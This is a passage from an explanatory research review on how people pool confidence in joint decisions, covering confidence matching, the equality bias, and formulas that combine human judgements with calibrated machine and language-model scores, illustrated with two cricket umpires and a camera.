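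The best evidence that discussion improves on the rule comes from tasks where people can share reasons, such as a proof, that a confidence rating can't convey. On the questions that most people got right, Koriat's real pairs scored 87.5%, significantly more than the rule's 84.0%. Koriat also cites a study by Hautz and colleagues in which medical students diagnosed cases more accurately in pairs than alone, but applying the rule to their separate answers gave no improvement. In another study, by Trouche and colleagues, groups solving reasoning problems tended to adopt the correct answer even when its supporter was less confident.

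For brief, noisy displays, most of the benefit seems to come from pooling. Similar partners can get it just by following the more confident one, while unequal partners need a way to learn whose confidence deserves more weight. Neither requires a conversation, so a partner that can't converse can still contribute. Koriat's students gave only an answer and a confidence rating for each trial, with no explanation to their partners. The camera system can give Qodrat the same information, even though it can't explain why it called the foot over the line.

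## How people misjudge each other's reliability

Following the more confident person works best when both people mean the same thing by their confidence. Bang asked 154 people how likely they were to be right when they used phrases such as "pretty sure" in everyday conversation. The average answers followed the expected order, from "not so sure" up to "absolutely sure", but the answers for any single phrase varied widely from person to person.

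Suppose Qodrat says he is "fairly sure" whenever he thinks he has at least a 60% chance of being right, while Jalal says so only when he thinks his chance is at least 90%. The foot is always 2 cm from the line, so Jalal alone is right 84% of the time and Qodrat 69%. When they disagree, they follow whoever is "fairly sure", and they toss a coin if both or neither are. They then choose Qodrat's answer in 61% of their disagreements, although Jalal is right in 70% of them. Together they are right 80% of the time, less often than Jalal alone (own calculation).

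Either umpire could try to adjust to the other's scale, but learning what each phrase means would take many deliveries, and both would be adjusting at the same time. Bang describes the resulting regress, in which I have to estimate your scale to choose mine, then estimate your estimate of mine, then your estimate of my estimate of yours.

### Matching confidence

According to Bang, people use a shortcut called confidence matching, in which partners come to express high and low confidence about equally often. He tested this on the contrast task with 60 pairs of men who could not talk to each other. Each man chose a display and rated his confidence from 1 to 6, and the computer then used the more confident answer as the pair's decision.

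Thirty of the pairs, in Tehran, did 160 trials alone and 160 with their partner. The correlation between partners' average confidence, after allowing for accuracy, was 0.28 when they worked alone and 0.69 when they worked together. A man's confidence rating on one trial also tended to follow his partner's rating on the trial before. The gap between partners' accuracies was slightly larger when they worked together, so the higher correlation did not come from their becoming more alike in skill. Average confidence was 3.00 alone and 2.94 together, so partners did not keep raising their confidence to exceed each other's. The other 30 pairs, in Oxford, worked together for 384 trials and also matched each other's confidence, even though half of them used a continuous scale.

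The table shows what matching would do for Qodrat and Jalal, who still toss a coin when both or neither of them are "fairly sure". All the figures are this report's own calculations.

| Meaning of "fairly sure" | How often Qodrat says it | How often Jalal says it | Disagreements Qodrat wins | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qodrat from 60%, Jalal from 90% | 72% | 48% | 61% | 80% |
| Matched | 50% | 50% | 48% | 82% |
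| From 75% for both | 33% | 73% | 28% | 85% |

Matching confidence is better than letting the more confident but less accurate umpire dominate, but the pair still does worse than Jalal alone, who is right 84% of the time. Once they match, Jalal is right 96% of the time when he is "fairly sure", and Qodrat is right 79% of the time. If both are "fairly sure" and they disagree, Jalal is right 86% of the time, but they can't tell from what they said that they should prefer his answer. For "fairly sure" to mean the same accuracy from both of them, Jalal would have to sound sure more than twice as often as Qodrat, which could easily seem arrogant.

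Matching would work well for two umpires as good as Jalal. "Fairly sure" would mean 96% for both, and together they would be right 90% of the time. Bang similarly concluded from modelling the real pairs that matching is a good strategy for equally accurate partners, and also for partners who are poor judges of which of them is better.

### Giving both opinions equal weight

In Bang's matching experiments, a fixed rule combined the two answers. In *Equality bias impairs collective decision making across cultures*, Mahmoodi and colleagues (2015) instead let people overrule the more confident partner. They found that people give the two opinions nearly equal weight even when one partner is clearly better, and called this the equality bias.

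Bang's thesis describes the experiments in detail. They used the contrast task with markers and feedback, as in the earlier experiments without talk, and a randomly chosen partner settled each disagreement. The analysis assumed that this person added up the two markers as

DV = p_s r_s + γ p_o r_o

and chose a display according to the sign of the total. Here r_s and r_o are the positions of the person's own marker and the partner's, negative for the first display and positive for the second. The model estimates from the feedback how often each of them is right, which gives p_s and p_o. The remaining number, γ, is the extra weight the person gives to the partner.

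At a γ of 1, p already gives the more accurate partner slightly more weight, but not enough. If the markers showed each umpire's ratio of impression to noise, the best γ would be 0.61 for Jalal and 1.64 for Qodrat (own calculation). Two umpires who both used a γ of 1 would therefore show an equality bias.

For each participant, the experimenters compared the γ that best described his choices with the γ that would have made the joint decisions most accurate. The table gives the p-values for the two differences.

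| Experiment | Pairs | Weaker partner gave too little weight to the other | Stronger partner gave too much weight to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, Iran and China | 47 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.028 |
| Running score of both partners' accuracy | 11 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.004 |
| Hidden noise for the weaker partner | 23 | p = 0.003 | p = 0.039 |
| Bets of up to £1 in place of ratings | 17 | p = 0.001 | p < 0.001 |

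In the first experiment, the weaker partners followed the other person in 50% of the disagreements they settled, and the stronger partners did so in 41%. Overall, people slightly favoured their own answers, but the stronger partners should have kept theirs more often than they did.

The bias looked much the same in Denmark, China and Iran, although the three countries differ greatly in how far people say they trust strangers. In a world survey, 71% of respondents in Norway and Sweden, which stood in for Denmark, said that most people can be trusted, compared with 52% in China and, according to Bang, 11% in Iran.

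These men could see from the running score after every trial which of them was more accurate, so forgetting can't explain their weights.

However, the method exaggerates the bias. Each person settled perhaps 50 disagreements (own estimate), and the "best" γ is the value that would have worked best on that small sample. If two people are equally good, luck will make one look better, and the "best" weights will favour that person. Both will then seem biased towards equality even if they weighted each other perfectly. Bang rejects regression to the mean as an explanation, but his reasons don't address this problem. The experiment with hidden noise is the best protection against it, because the experimenters deliberately made one partner worse. The bias was still there, though the evidence that stronger partners gave their partners too much weight is fairly weak.

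Bang suggests several causes of the equality bias. Partners may want to share the blame for mistakes. The weaker one may fear being left out, and the stronger one may want to seem considerate. Or the bias may follow from confidence matching: if two people have made their confidence ratings similar and take them at face value, they will give each other similar weight without any wish to be fair. Partners' average ratings in the first experiment did correlate, at 0.51, so confidence matching and the equality bias may be partly the same thing measured in two ways.

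The bias also depends on whether partners decide privately before they confer. In *Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias*, pairs doing a visual search task gave too much credit to the less reliable partner when both first decided privately. When they negotiated immediately instead, the more reliable partner dominated, and pairs that had gained nothing from working together improved. This was also true when the experimenters secretly added noise to one partner's display. So people can sometimes tell whose view is better and act on it, but perhaps find it harder once both have committed to an answer.

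Two hormone experiments offer a little evidence that the cause is social. One is the testosterone experiment described earlier. The other, reported in *Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making*, was a placebo-controlled trial in which the equality bias weakened under oxytocin, with better partners following worse ones less and worse partners following better ones more. This second result is weak evidence because it appeared only between 49 and 60 minutes after the dose, in an exploratory analysis, and the researchers had predicted that oxytocin would make pairs do worse.

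### Misjudging who is more precise

Unequal pairs might also fail because they misjudge how unequal they are. Massoni and Roux (2017), in *Optimal group decision*, assume that how well people combine their information depends on how well they judge its relative precision. In their two perceptual experiments, pairs interacted and reported their confidence. Taking account of the members' confidence in their own precision improved predictions of a pair's performance.

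The WCS model instead attributes the failure to communication. In Bahrami and colleagues' account, Jalal receives only the ratio of Qodrat's impression to his noise and can't separate the two. If Massoni and Roux are right, the umpires could share everything they know and still fail because they misjudge their precision.

The two explanations can predict exactly the same results. Let r be the true ratio of the weaker slope to the stronger, and let r̂ be the ratio the pair believes in. Suppose the partners share their full impressions and weight them by what they believe to be the precision of each. Relative to the stronger partner's z, the weaker partner's z then gets a weight of

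k = r̂²/r

WCS gives both z values equal weight, so k is 1. A pair that shares everything but believes its ratio is √r will therefore make the same decisions as a WCS pair (own derivation). For Qodrat and Jalal, this would mean believing that Qodrat is 1.4 times as noisy as Jalal when he is twice as noisy. So a loss in very unequal pairs does not prove that people communicate only a ratio.

In the earlier experiment with randomly switching noise, pairs performed only as well as their better member at a slope ratio of about 0.43, below the 0.58 expected if they had shared raw impressions and believed they were equally precise. Each person therefore seems to have allowed for their own noise to some extent.

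Equally good partners would provide a cleaner test. WCS predicts a collective benefit of 1.41 for them if each scales their impression correctly. If they share everything but wrongly believe that one of them is twice as noisy as the other, the benefit should drop to 1.21 (own calculation). An experimenter could ask partners beforehand how accurate each one is, then check whether these beliefs predict the benefit when the partners' slopes are equal.

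Telling unequal partners their true slopes would also help, and should fix the problem if it is only that they can't put σ into words. The men with the running score had nearly this information and still gave poor weights, so neither missing information nor ignorance of who was better seems to be the whole explanation. But the pairs who exchanged only markers tended to do better than WCS allows. People can apparently learn something about reliability from feedback, but they don't always use it.

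### Habitually confident people

Some people are more confident than others whatever the task, a tendency psychologists call trait confidence. It is related to ability but distinct from it. In their 2026 study of 105 pairs, Blanchard and colleagues screened 1,189 people on two reasoning tests and invited those who were unusually confident or unconfident. They then compared how much each kind of pair improved on its members' first answers to general knowledge questions.

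| Members of the pair | Average confidence in the screening tests | Gain after seeing the partner's answer and rating | Gain after talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both unconfident | 54% | 8.7 points | 6.6 points |
| One of each | 69% | 4.6 points | 10.3 points |
| Both confident | 83% | 5.9 points | 10.4 points |

Mixed pairs gained least from ratings alone, as one would expect if the more confident person had too much influence. Their gain more than doubled when they talked. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that discussion makes confident people reconsider their first answer.

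This result doesn't clearly demonstrate the scale problem, because the members' scales didn't differ much. When people answered the general knowledge questions alone, the unconfident pairs averaged 68% confidence and the confident pairs 72%. The gap had been 29 points in the screening tests. The mixed pairs gained less from ratings than the unconfident pairs did, but the difference is not quite significant (p = 0.07, own calculation). Each condition had only ten questions, which measured accuracy rather unreliably.

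The study also looked for matching within a single question. The gap between partners' confidence narrowed by 6.8 points after they saw each other's ratings and by 5.8 points after they talked, but barely changed when people answered twice alone. After talking, pairs whose confidence converged more did not gain more accuracy. This kind of convergence isn't necessarily a mistake, because two people who have shared all their evidence should end up equally confident. It becomes a problem when they carry a matched confidence scale into the next question, before they know each other's answer.

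How much a pair should value habitual confidence depends on whether confident people are also better at the task. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, treat ability and confidence as separate ingredients of a successful pair and recommend "equal parts" of each in the subtitle. They also describe an earlier study in which deciding together added more errors for overconfident pairs than for well-calibrated or underconfident ones. Matching confidence discards useful information if a person's usual confidence partly reflects skill, but loses little if it mostly reflects temperament.

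### Partners generated by a computer

With two real people, it is hard to tell who is adapting to whom, so several experimenters have replaced one partner with a computer program while letting the participant believe it was a person.

In *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence*, Esmaily, Zabbah and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. Twelve people took part in the first study and 15 in a preregistered repeat. Participants were more confident when their partner was more confident, by about 1.4 points on a six-point scale in the first study and 0.5 in the second. They also answered slightly faster but were no more accurate.

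Participants' pupils were larger between trials when they worked with an unconfident partner. Esmaily and colleagues take this as a sign that participants felt less certain and weren't just copying their partner's style of reporting. Pupils also respond to effort and arousal, as the researchers acknowledge, so the evidence is indirect.

Friedemann, Bang and Yeung (2025), in *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching*, used people's behaviour to look for changes in their private confidence. In two experiments, with 29 and 59 participants, people judged dots or colours alongside two invented partners. Both partners were right about 80% of the time, but one averaged 67% confidence and the other 92%. On a third of the trials, participants could look at an easier version of the display before giving their final answer, and those who privately felt sure had less reason to look.

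In one condition, participants got feedback after every trial, and the more confident answer counted for the pair. Their stated confidence was about 7.5 points higher with the bolder partner, but they didn't ask for a second look any less often. They seem to have changed what they reported without changing what they believed. In the other condition, there was no feedback and no joint answer. With the bolder partner, stated confidence was 4.5 points higher in the first experiment and 5.7 in the second, and people asked for a second look slightly less often. The difference in second looks was not significant in either experiment (p = 0.09 and p = 0.10), so the evidence that people's private confidence changed is weaker than the evidence that their stated confidence did.

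The partner's style affected people's confidence ratings as much as being right did. On average, people were only about five points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. But matching did not make the ratings any worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their metacognitive sensitivity was the same with both partners, with an AUC of 0.66 in the first experiment and 0.67 in the second.

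Friedemann and colleagues disagree with Esmaily and colleagues about whether people's private confidence changes along with the confidence they report. In both studies, participants got feedback and the more confident answer counted for the pair. Under these conditions, Friedemann's participants changed only their reports, but pupil size in Esmaily's study suggested that private confidence changed too. Either pupil size reflected something other than uncertainty, or asking for another look, the measure Friedemann used, is too crude to detect a small private change.

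People also converge when they have no joint decision to influence. In *Confidence over competence* (Schneider, Calapai and colleagues, 2025), pairs of participants tracked moving dots with joysticks, tilting them further when they were surer. Partners could see each other's direction and tilt in real time, but earned money separately. Most participants became more confident than they had been alone, but average accuracy did not improve. The partners' accuracy and confidence converged, which helped the weaker partner and harmed the better one. Wanting an equal say can't explain the convergence, since nobody had a say in anyone else's result.

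### With a partner that isn't a person

The scale problem can also arise with a camera, since its 0.7 can be as hard to interpret as Jalal's "fairly sure". Misjudged precision would persist too, because part of the error lies in how Qodrat judges his own eyesight. An umpire who wrongly thinks he sees as well as the camera will give its judgement the wrong weight, whether or not politeness influences him.

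A camera with fixed software doesn't adapt to Qodrat, so any confidence matching between them is one-sided. This removes the regress that Bang describes and makes the camera's confidence scale easier to learn. But the invented partners in the experiments didn't adapt either, and people still shifted their confidence towards that of these partners. Participants thought the partners were human, so it's unclear from these experiments how much of the shift depends on that belief. However, people also shift their confidence towards that of an AI.

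The equality bias is the distortion most likely to weaken when the partner is a machine. An umpire doesn't need to spare a camera's feelings or look considerate in front of it, but might still want to share the blame with it. If the bias comes from taking similar-looking ratings at face value, it could persist in full. Repeating the hidden-noise experiment while telling half the participants that their partner is a machine would help to separate these causes.

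Hiding the camera's score until Qodrat has given his own rating won't prevent matching. Bang's and Friedemann's participants also gave their ratings first, and what they had seen on earlier trials still shifted those ratings. If engineers work out what Qodrat's "80%" means while he is paired with a camera that gives low confidence scores, and a software update then raises those scores, his "80%" may no longer mean the same thing.

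## Combining a human answer with a machine score by formula

If Qodrat reads the camera's score and then decides himself, he may give the score the wrong weight for any of these reasons. A formula can instead weight his answer and the score by their past records. The arithmetic is short, but whoever sets it up has to know what each number already includes.

### Four steps

Suppose 10% of deliveries are no-balls. On one delivery, the camera outputs 0.30 for "over". Qodrat hasn't seen the score and is 60% sure the foot was over. Their judgements are conditionally independent. All figures for Qodrat and the camera in this section are this report's own calculations.

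Engineers first calibrate the camera's score. They run the camera on deliveries with known foot positions and count how often the foot was over the line when the score was close to 0.30. Counting takes a lot of data. If 30 of 100 such deliveries were no-balls, the true rate could plausibly be from 21% to 39%. With fewer cases, engineers can fit one curve to all the scores. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, and isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down.

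*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) compares Platt scaling and isotonic regression on forecasts by the language model Claude Sonnet 4. Platt scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency, from 0.104 to 0.034, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.038. The AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores, stayed at 0.72, compared with 0.96 for the human baseline.

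The second step is to turn the calibrated score into log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If the camera's 0.30 is already calibrated, its log odds are −0.85. A score of exactly 1 would have infinite log odds, so nothing Qodrat reported could change the result. Engineers therefore need to cap the scores at the highest accuracy their test data support.

Next, we convert Qodrat's answer into a likelihood ratio for the formula. If his 60% is a calibrated probability, it already includes the base rate. His odds are 1.5 to 1, and the odds before anyone looked were 1 to 9, so what he saw multiplied the odds by 13.5.

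The last step is to add the log odds and subtract those of the base rate, which would otherwise count twice:

L(pair) = L(camera) + L(Qodrat) − L(base rate)

| | Probability of "over" | Log odds | Log likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | −2.20 | |
| Camera | 30% | −0.85 | 1.35 |
| Qodrat | 60% | 0.41 | 2.60 |
| Pair | 85% | 1.76 | 3.95 |
| Pair, without subtracting the base rate | 39% | −0.44 | |

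The pair should be 85% confident in "over", more than Qodrat or the camera alone. Both figures are evidence for "over", because even the camera's 0.30, which may look like evidence against a no-ball, is three times the base rate. Without subtracting the base rate, the result is 39% and the pair makes the opposite call. A plain average, 45%, also gives the wrong call.

39% would be right if Qodrat ignored how rare no-balls are and reported only how the landing looked to him. His 60% would then mean a likelihood ratio of 1.5, with no base rate to remove. He may not know whether he takes that rarity into account. But engineers can calibrate his ratings on past deliveries, as they do the camera's scores, and the resulting figures always include the base rate of those deliveries.

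Qodrat would often say only "yes" or "no". Suppose he calls 80% of no-balls and wrongly calls 10% of fair deliveries. Doctors would say he has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, using "sensitivity" more narrowly than the research on pairs does. His "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.1, or 8. The camera's odds of 3 to 7 become 24 to 7, so the pair should be 77% confident in "over". If he says "no", the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.9 and the probability drops to 9%.

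Here there is no base rate to subtract, because engineers measure the 80% on no-balls and the 10% on fair deliveries. But the share of his "yes" calls that are right does include the base rate, and it is only 47% when a tenth of deliveries are no-balls. Someone who combined that 47% with the camera's score without subtracting the base rate would get 28% instead of 77%.

The base rate also matters when a machine moves from the laboratory to the field. Suppose the engineers tested the camera on equal numbers of no-balls and fair deliveries, and its score of 0.70 is calibrated for that set. In a match where 10% of deliveries are no-balls, the same score corresponds to a 21% chance of a no-ball. This correction assumes that no-balls in the match look like those in the tests. Qodrat's rates may shift too, since people tend to say "yes" less often when the target is rare.

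If the two judgements share errors, adding their log likelihood ratios overstates the evidence. *Tell Me Why* (2025) derives a weight of 1/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) for each ratio, where n is the number of equally good judges and ρ is the correlation between their evidence. With two judges and a ρ of 0.4, the 85% would drop to 65%. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) gives a fuller model for pooling probabilities from people and machines, which also allows for each judge's bias, calibration and accuracy.

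### Many labels and a confusion matrix

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, extended the yes-or-no calculation to any number of labels. The person gives one label, and the machine gives a probability for every label.

They calibrate the machine by temperature scaling, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With two labels, this divides the log odds by T, so a T above 1 corrects overconfidence. They describe the person with a confusion matrix, a table of how often people answer i when the true label is j. Then they multiply:

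P(j | person answers i) = φ_ij m_j / Σ_k φ_ik m_k

Here φ_ij is an entry in the confusion matrix and m_j is the machine's calibrated probability for label j. With two labels, the matrix contains only Qodrat's rates of saying "yes" and "no" to each kind of delivery, and the formula gives the same 77%.

In one of the paper's examples, a person answers "dog" for a picture of a bear. The network gives "bear" a probability of 0.86, which calibration lowers to 0.78, and combining this with the person's answer lowers it to 0.74. The person's mistake has little effect because the network gave "dog" a very low probability. If people answer "dog" ten times as often for dogs as for bears, that probability must have been less than 3% (own calculation).

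Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on two sets of images that people had labelled online. CIFAR-10H has 10 categories. ImageNet-16H has 16, and noise makes its images harder to recognise. The table shows the share of wrong labels.

| Images and network | People | Network | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-164 | 4.62% | 6.10% | 2.85% |
| ImageNet-16H, VGG-19 | 9.99% | 11.1% | 6.62% |

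The network was less accurate than people in both cases, yet the combination made 34% to 38% fewer errors than people alone (own calculation). Each person had labelled only a small part of the images, so "people" here means one randomly chosen human answer per image. Kerrigan and colleagues also fitted the method to individual participants and got similar results.

The method needed as few as ten labelled images, which is surprising because its matrix has at least 100 entries. It starts from an assumed matrix in which people are equally good at every category. Ten images can hardly change that matrix, so they probably help mainly by setting the temperature.

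Kerrigan and colleagues also tried using only the network's label, without its probabilities. This version failed on CIFAR-10H and needed a lot of labelled data to work on ImageNet-16H. It resembles the case of two umpires who exchange only votes and so can't do better than the more accurate one.

In another test, the researchers varied only a network's temperature, which changes its confidence but not its answers. When the network was very overconfident, the combination made about as many errors as the network alone, because the person could rarely outweigh it. When it was very underconfident, the combination mostly followed the person. Two equally accurate machines can therefore differ a lot in how much they help a person, unless someone calibrates them first.

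### What one label leaves out

A confusion matrix treats every "dog" answer from a person the same, however sure the person was. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) worked out what is lost by ignoring the person's confidence.

An observer is calibrated for a grouping of cases if the observer's probabilities match the actual frequencies within each group. If all cases are in one group, a calibrated observer can state only the base rate, and finer groups reflect more knowledge. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that Kerrigan's formula preserves the machine's calibration if the person and the machine are conditionally independent. The formula generally loses the person's calibration, even if the person's private beliefs are perfectly calibrated.

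Suppose no-balls and fair deliveries are equally common, and half are in good light and half in poor light. Qodrat makes the right call 95% of the time in good light and 55% in poor light. Overall he is right 75% of the time, so each of his calls has a likelihood ratio of 3. The camera works equally well in any light. On one delivery it outputs 0.30 for "over", and Qodrat says "over".

| | Probability of "over" | Best call |
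|---|---|---|
| Formula, whatever the light | 56% | Over |
| True value in good light | 89% | Over |
| True value in poor light | 34% | Behind |

The 56% is correct as an average across all such deliveries. But in poor light the pair should follow the camera, and the formula gives the opposite call. Qodrat can see how good the light is, but the formula doesn't receive this information when he reports only "over".

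In a simulation, Nalisnick and colleagues combined a machine's probabilities with a person's label in the best possible way. The combination had no calibration error within the machine's groups, but an ECE of 0.09 to 0.14 within the person's groups. The person in their model picks labels at random in proportion to their beliefs, so someone who is 70% sure of "over" says it 70% of the time. Asking that person for many independent answers would therefore recover the belief. For real people, a confidence rating is a more practical way to recover some of it.

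A better machine can also break the assumption of conditional independence. Suppose the camera improves until its score reflects everything anyone could learn from the view of the foot. It outputs 0.80, and Qodrat says "over". With a likelihood ratio of 3 for his call, the formula gives 92%, but the correct probability is still 80%. His call is based on the same view as the score, so the formula counts that evidence twice.

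Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this overconfidence occurs when the machine's probabilities are perfect, the cases are uncertain and the person's answers are informative. It need not occur if the person has separate information. Their example is a doctor who has cared for a patient for years and knows things that a medical AI system can't.

They tested the idea by varying the temperature of image classifiers. On ImageNet-16H, where people and the network were given the same images, the best-calibrated version of the network never gave the best combination. They also used HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion images, with computer programs in place of people. The best-calibrated classifier gave the best combination when the program had only the patient's age and sex and the location of the lesion. But when the program had the same images as the classifier, the worst-calibrated classifier gave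 the most accurate combination.

Temperature is only a rough proxy for a machine's quality, though, because changing it makes the probabilities more or less extreme without giving the network new information about the image. Kerrigan and colleagues found that a calibrated network gave better combinations than very overconfident or underconfident ones. This may seem to conflict with the results on ImageNet-16H, but both can be true if the best temperature is close to the calibrated one without being equal to it.

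Estimating the weights from cases that both the person and the machine judged can reduce the double counting. If Qodrat's call adds nothing to the camera's score, a regression on both will give his call a weight near zero. Kerrigan and colleagues tried such a regression, which sometimes made slightly fewer errors than their own formula but needed far more labelled images.

### Ratings and correlated evidence

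In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) asked people for a label and a confidence rating of low, medium or high. Their model also estimates how strongly people's and machines' evidence is correlated.

The model assumes that the person and the machine each have an internal score for every label, and that the true label's score tends to be higher than the rest. Their scores for the same label can be correlated. The machine's scores can be recovered from its probabilities. Because the person's scores can't be observed, the model treats the person's answer as a slightly noisy choice of their highest-scoring label, and the rating as a rough indication of how high that score was.

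Steyvers and colleagues first fit the model to images with known labels to estimate the average scores, the rating thresholds and the correlation. For a new image, they use the fitted model to infer the most probable true label from the person's label, the person's rating and the machine's probabilities.

A group of 145 people gave 28,997 answers on the ImageNet-16H images, a set of 1,200 photographs at four levels of noise. Five image networks classified the same images. In the main condition, the correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A network could therefore be a more useful second opinion than another person, even when it was less accurate.

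Steyvers and colleagues define complementarity more strictly than usual. A person and a machine must together beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines. If the two people are equally good, and so are the two machines, the condition in terms of d′ is

(d_H² + d_M² − 2ρ_HM d_H d_M)/(1 − ρ_HM²) > max[2d_H²/(1 + ρ_HH), 2d_M²/(1 + ρ_MM)]

where H stands for human and M for machine. The left side is the earlier formula for two observers with correlated errors. The right side applies the same formula to two people and to two machines.

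They used correlations of 0.33 between person and network, 0.62 between people and 0.71 between networks to predict when this happens. At those correlations, a network that is worse than the person needs at least 79% of the person's d′, and a person who is worse than the network needs at least 72% of the network's. If the person's and the network's errors were independent, 48% and 41% would be enough (own calculations).

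A person can use these limits to decide whether to add a machine or another person. The limits are much stricter than the condition for improving on the better partner. With a correlation of 0.33, adding even a person with half the network's d′ would improve on the network alone, though by less than 2% (own calculation).

Steyvers and colleagues also measured what each kind of confidence adds. The table shows how often the combination was right, averaged over the five networks. All four versions correct for categories that people or networks tend to confuse.

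| Information in addition to the two labels | Lowest noise | Highest noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 67.4% |
| Person's rating | 91.1% | 70.1% |
| Network's probabilities | 92.8% | 73.8% |
| Both | 93.3% | 74.8% |

The network's probabilities helped more than people's ratings, probably in part because the probabilities cover all 16 labels while a rating covers only the chosen one. The ratings still added 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points, a worthwhile gain for one extra question per image.

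### Regression on signed confidence

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, replaced this model with a logistic regression. For a question with two options, each member of the team contributes one number, x. Its size is the member's confidence, and its sign shows which option the member chose. The regression then estimates

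log odds of the first option = β₀ + β_H x_H + β_M x_M

The weights β turn each member's confidence into log odds, so the members can use different scales. A third member adds another term to the formula. The calculation takes seconds, whereas Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) estimated in the preprint of the study that the Bayesian model would need 12 or 13 days.

The main test was BrainBench, in which the task is to tell the real abstract of a neuroscience paper from a version with altered results. In all, 171 neuroscientists made 503 judgements on 100 pairs of abstracts and rated their confidence with a slider. The machines were three sizes of the language model Llama 2. Each chose the abstract with the lower perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to the model. The machine's confidence was the difference in perplexity between the two abstracts.

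The machines were slightly more accurate than the neuroscientists, but adding a person improved every team of one, two or three machines. A machine also did better with a person than with another machine (p < 0.01). When Yáñez and colleagues kept everyone's choices but gave every choice the same confidence, teams with a person no longer reliably beat those without one (p = 0.36).

The neuroscientists were more accurate when they were more confident. According to the preprint, they were right 63% of the time at low confidence, 67% at moderate confidence and 82% at high confidence. If both options are equally likely beforehand, their answers should get weights of 0.54, 0.69 and 1.51 in log odds (own calculation), so a high-confidence answer should count almost three times as much as a low-confidence one.

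The evidence that people improve the teams is weaker than the reported p < 0.0001 suggests. The test compares the teams' average accuracies, but the seven teams with a person all share the same 503 human judgements, so a lucky set of judgements would have raised the accuracy of all seven.

Yáñez and colleagues also applied the regression to the noisiest ImageNet-16H images. Adding a person again improved the machines' performance, but this time removing confidence made no significant difference to teams with a person (p = 0.77). They attribute this to the networks' probabilities, which were mostly high and so carried little information. That can't be the whole explanation, because Steyvers and colleagues used the same images and types of network, and in their model confidence raised accuracy from 67% to 75%.

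The way the regression codes the networks' probabilities may be partly responsible. In the published formula, the label the network chose enters with its probability, and every other label enters with minus its probability. A close runner-up with a probability of 0.40 therefore enters as −0.40, which is a worse score than the −0.001 given to a label the network has practically ruled out. This problem doesn't arise with two abstracts, where there is only one label besides the chosen one. The explanation is this report's own, and a regression on the log odds of each label would be an easy test of it.

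### Newer machines

These tests used old models: the image networks date from the 2010s, and Llama 2 from 2023. The experiments by Nalisnick and colleagues also used older image networks. Even in 2025, Yáñez and colleagues deliberately left out the best models on BrainBench, because a person may have little to add to a far better model. Nobody seems to have published a test of any of the three methods with a model released in 2026.

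Some related results involve stronger models. For *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft from February, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked 346 managers, three investors and a range of language models to predict which of 30 crowdfunding projects would raise more money. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put about 79% of pairs of projects in the right order, and the best human forecaster about 60%. No combination of people and models beat Gemini alone.

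Signal detection theory predicts roughly this result. Even with ideal weights and independent errors, a partner who is right 60% of the time could raise accuracy from 79% to only about 80%. If their errors had a correlation of about 0.3, the partner would add nothing (own calculations). A tournament with 30 projects is far too small to detect a gain of one percentage point.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system based on language models whose accuracy was closer to that of its human partners, the traders on prediction markets. The paper uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The system scored 0.126 and the market prices 0.111, but a combination of the two beat both. A market price already pools many people's judgements, so this doesn't show that a single person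 would have helped.

### A language model's stated confidence

Many people now get their second opinion from a language model, which can include a confidence level in its answer. This confidence level needs calibrating, just as the camera's score does.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. If a person disagrees with such a model on a question with two equally likely answers, a formula that uses the model's 88% unchanged will choose the person's answer only when the person is more than 88% sure, though anything above 79% should be enough.

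Like people, the models showed the hard-easy effect. For one set of questions, they had to guess the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and current age, and state the chance that the guess was close enough. When "close enough" meant within a year, the chance they stated averaged 34%, but the true chance was under 10%. On easier questions, they tended to be underconfident. A calibration curve fitted to a mixture of questions will therefore leave a model overconfident if people use the model mainly for hard ones.

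Models that reason at length before answering did better on the questions about age at death, with an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models. But a low ECE isn't enough. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model could achieve an ECE of zero by always stating its average accuracy, like the man who says "60%" every time.

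ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. These included spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic and questions that nobody could answer without having been at a certain place on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the result of guessing among four options and stating 25% every time.

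One person also answered all the questions, with internet access and a minute for each, and got a Brier score of 0.105. The Brier score rewards both accuracy and good confidence ratings. The person was right on 70.5% of questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 82.7%. If both had always stated their average accuracy as their confidence, the person would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. Their actual ratings improved the person's score by about 50% and Gemini's by about 28% (own calculations). This person's confidence may therefore have been more informative than Gemini's, although a single volunteer can't represent people in general.

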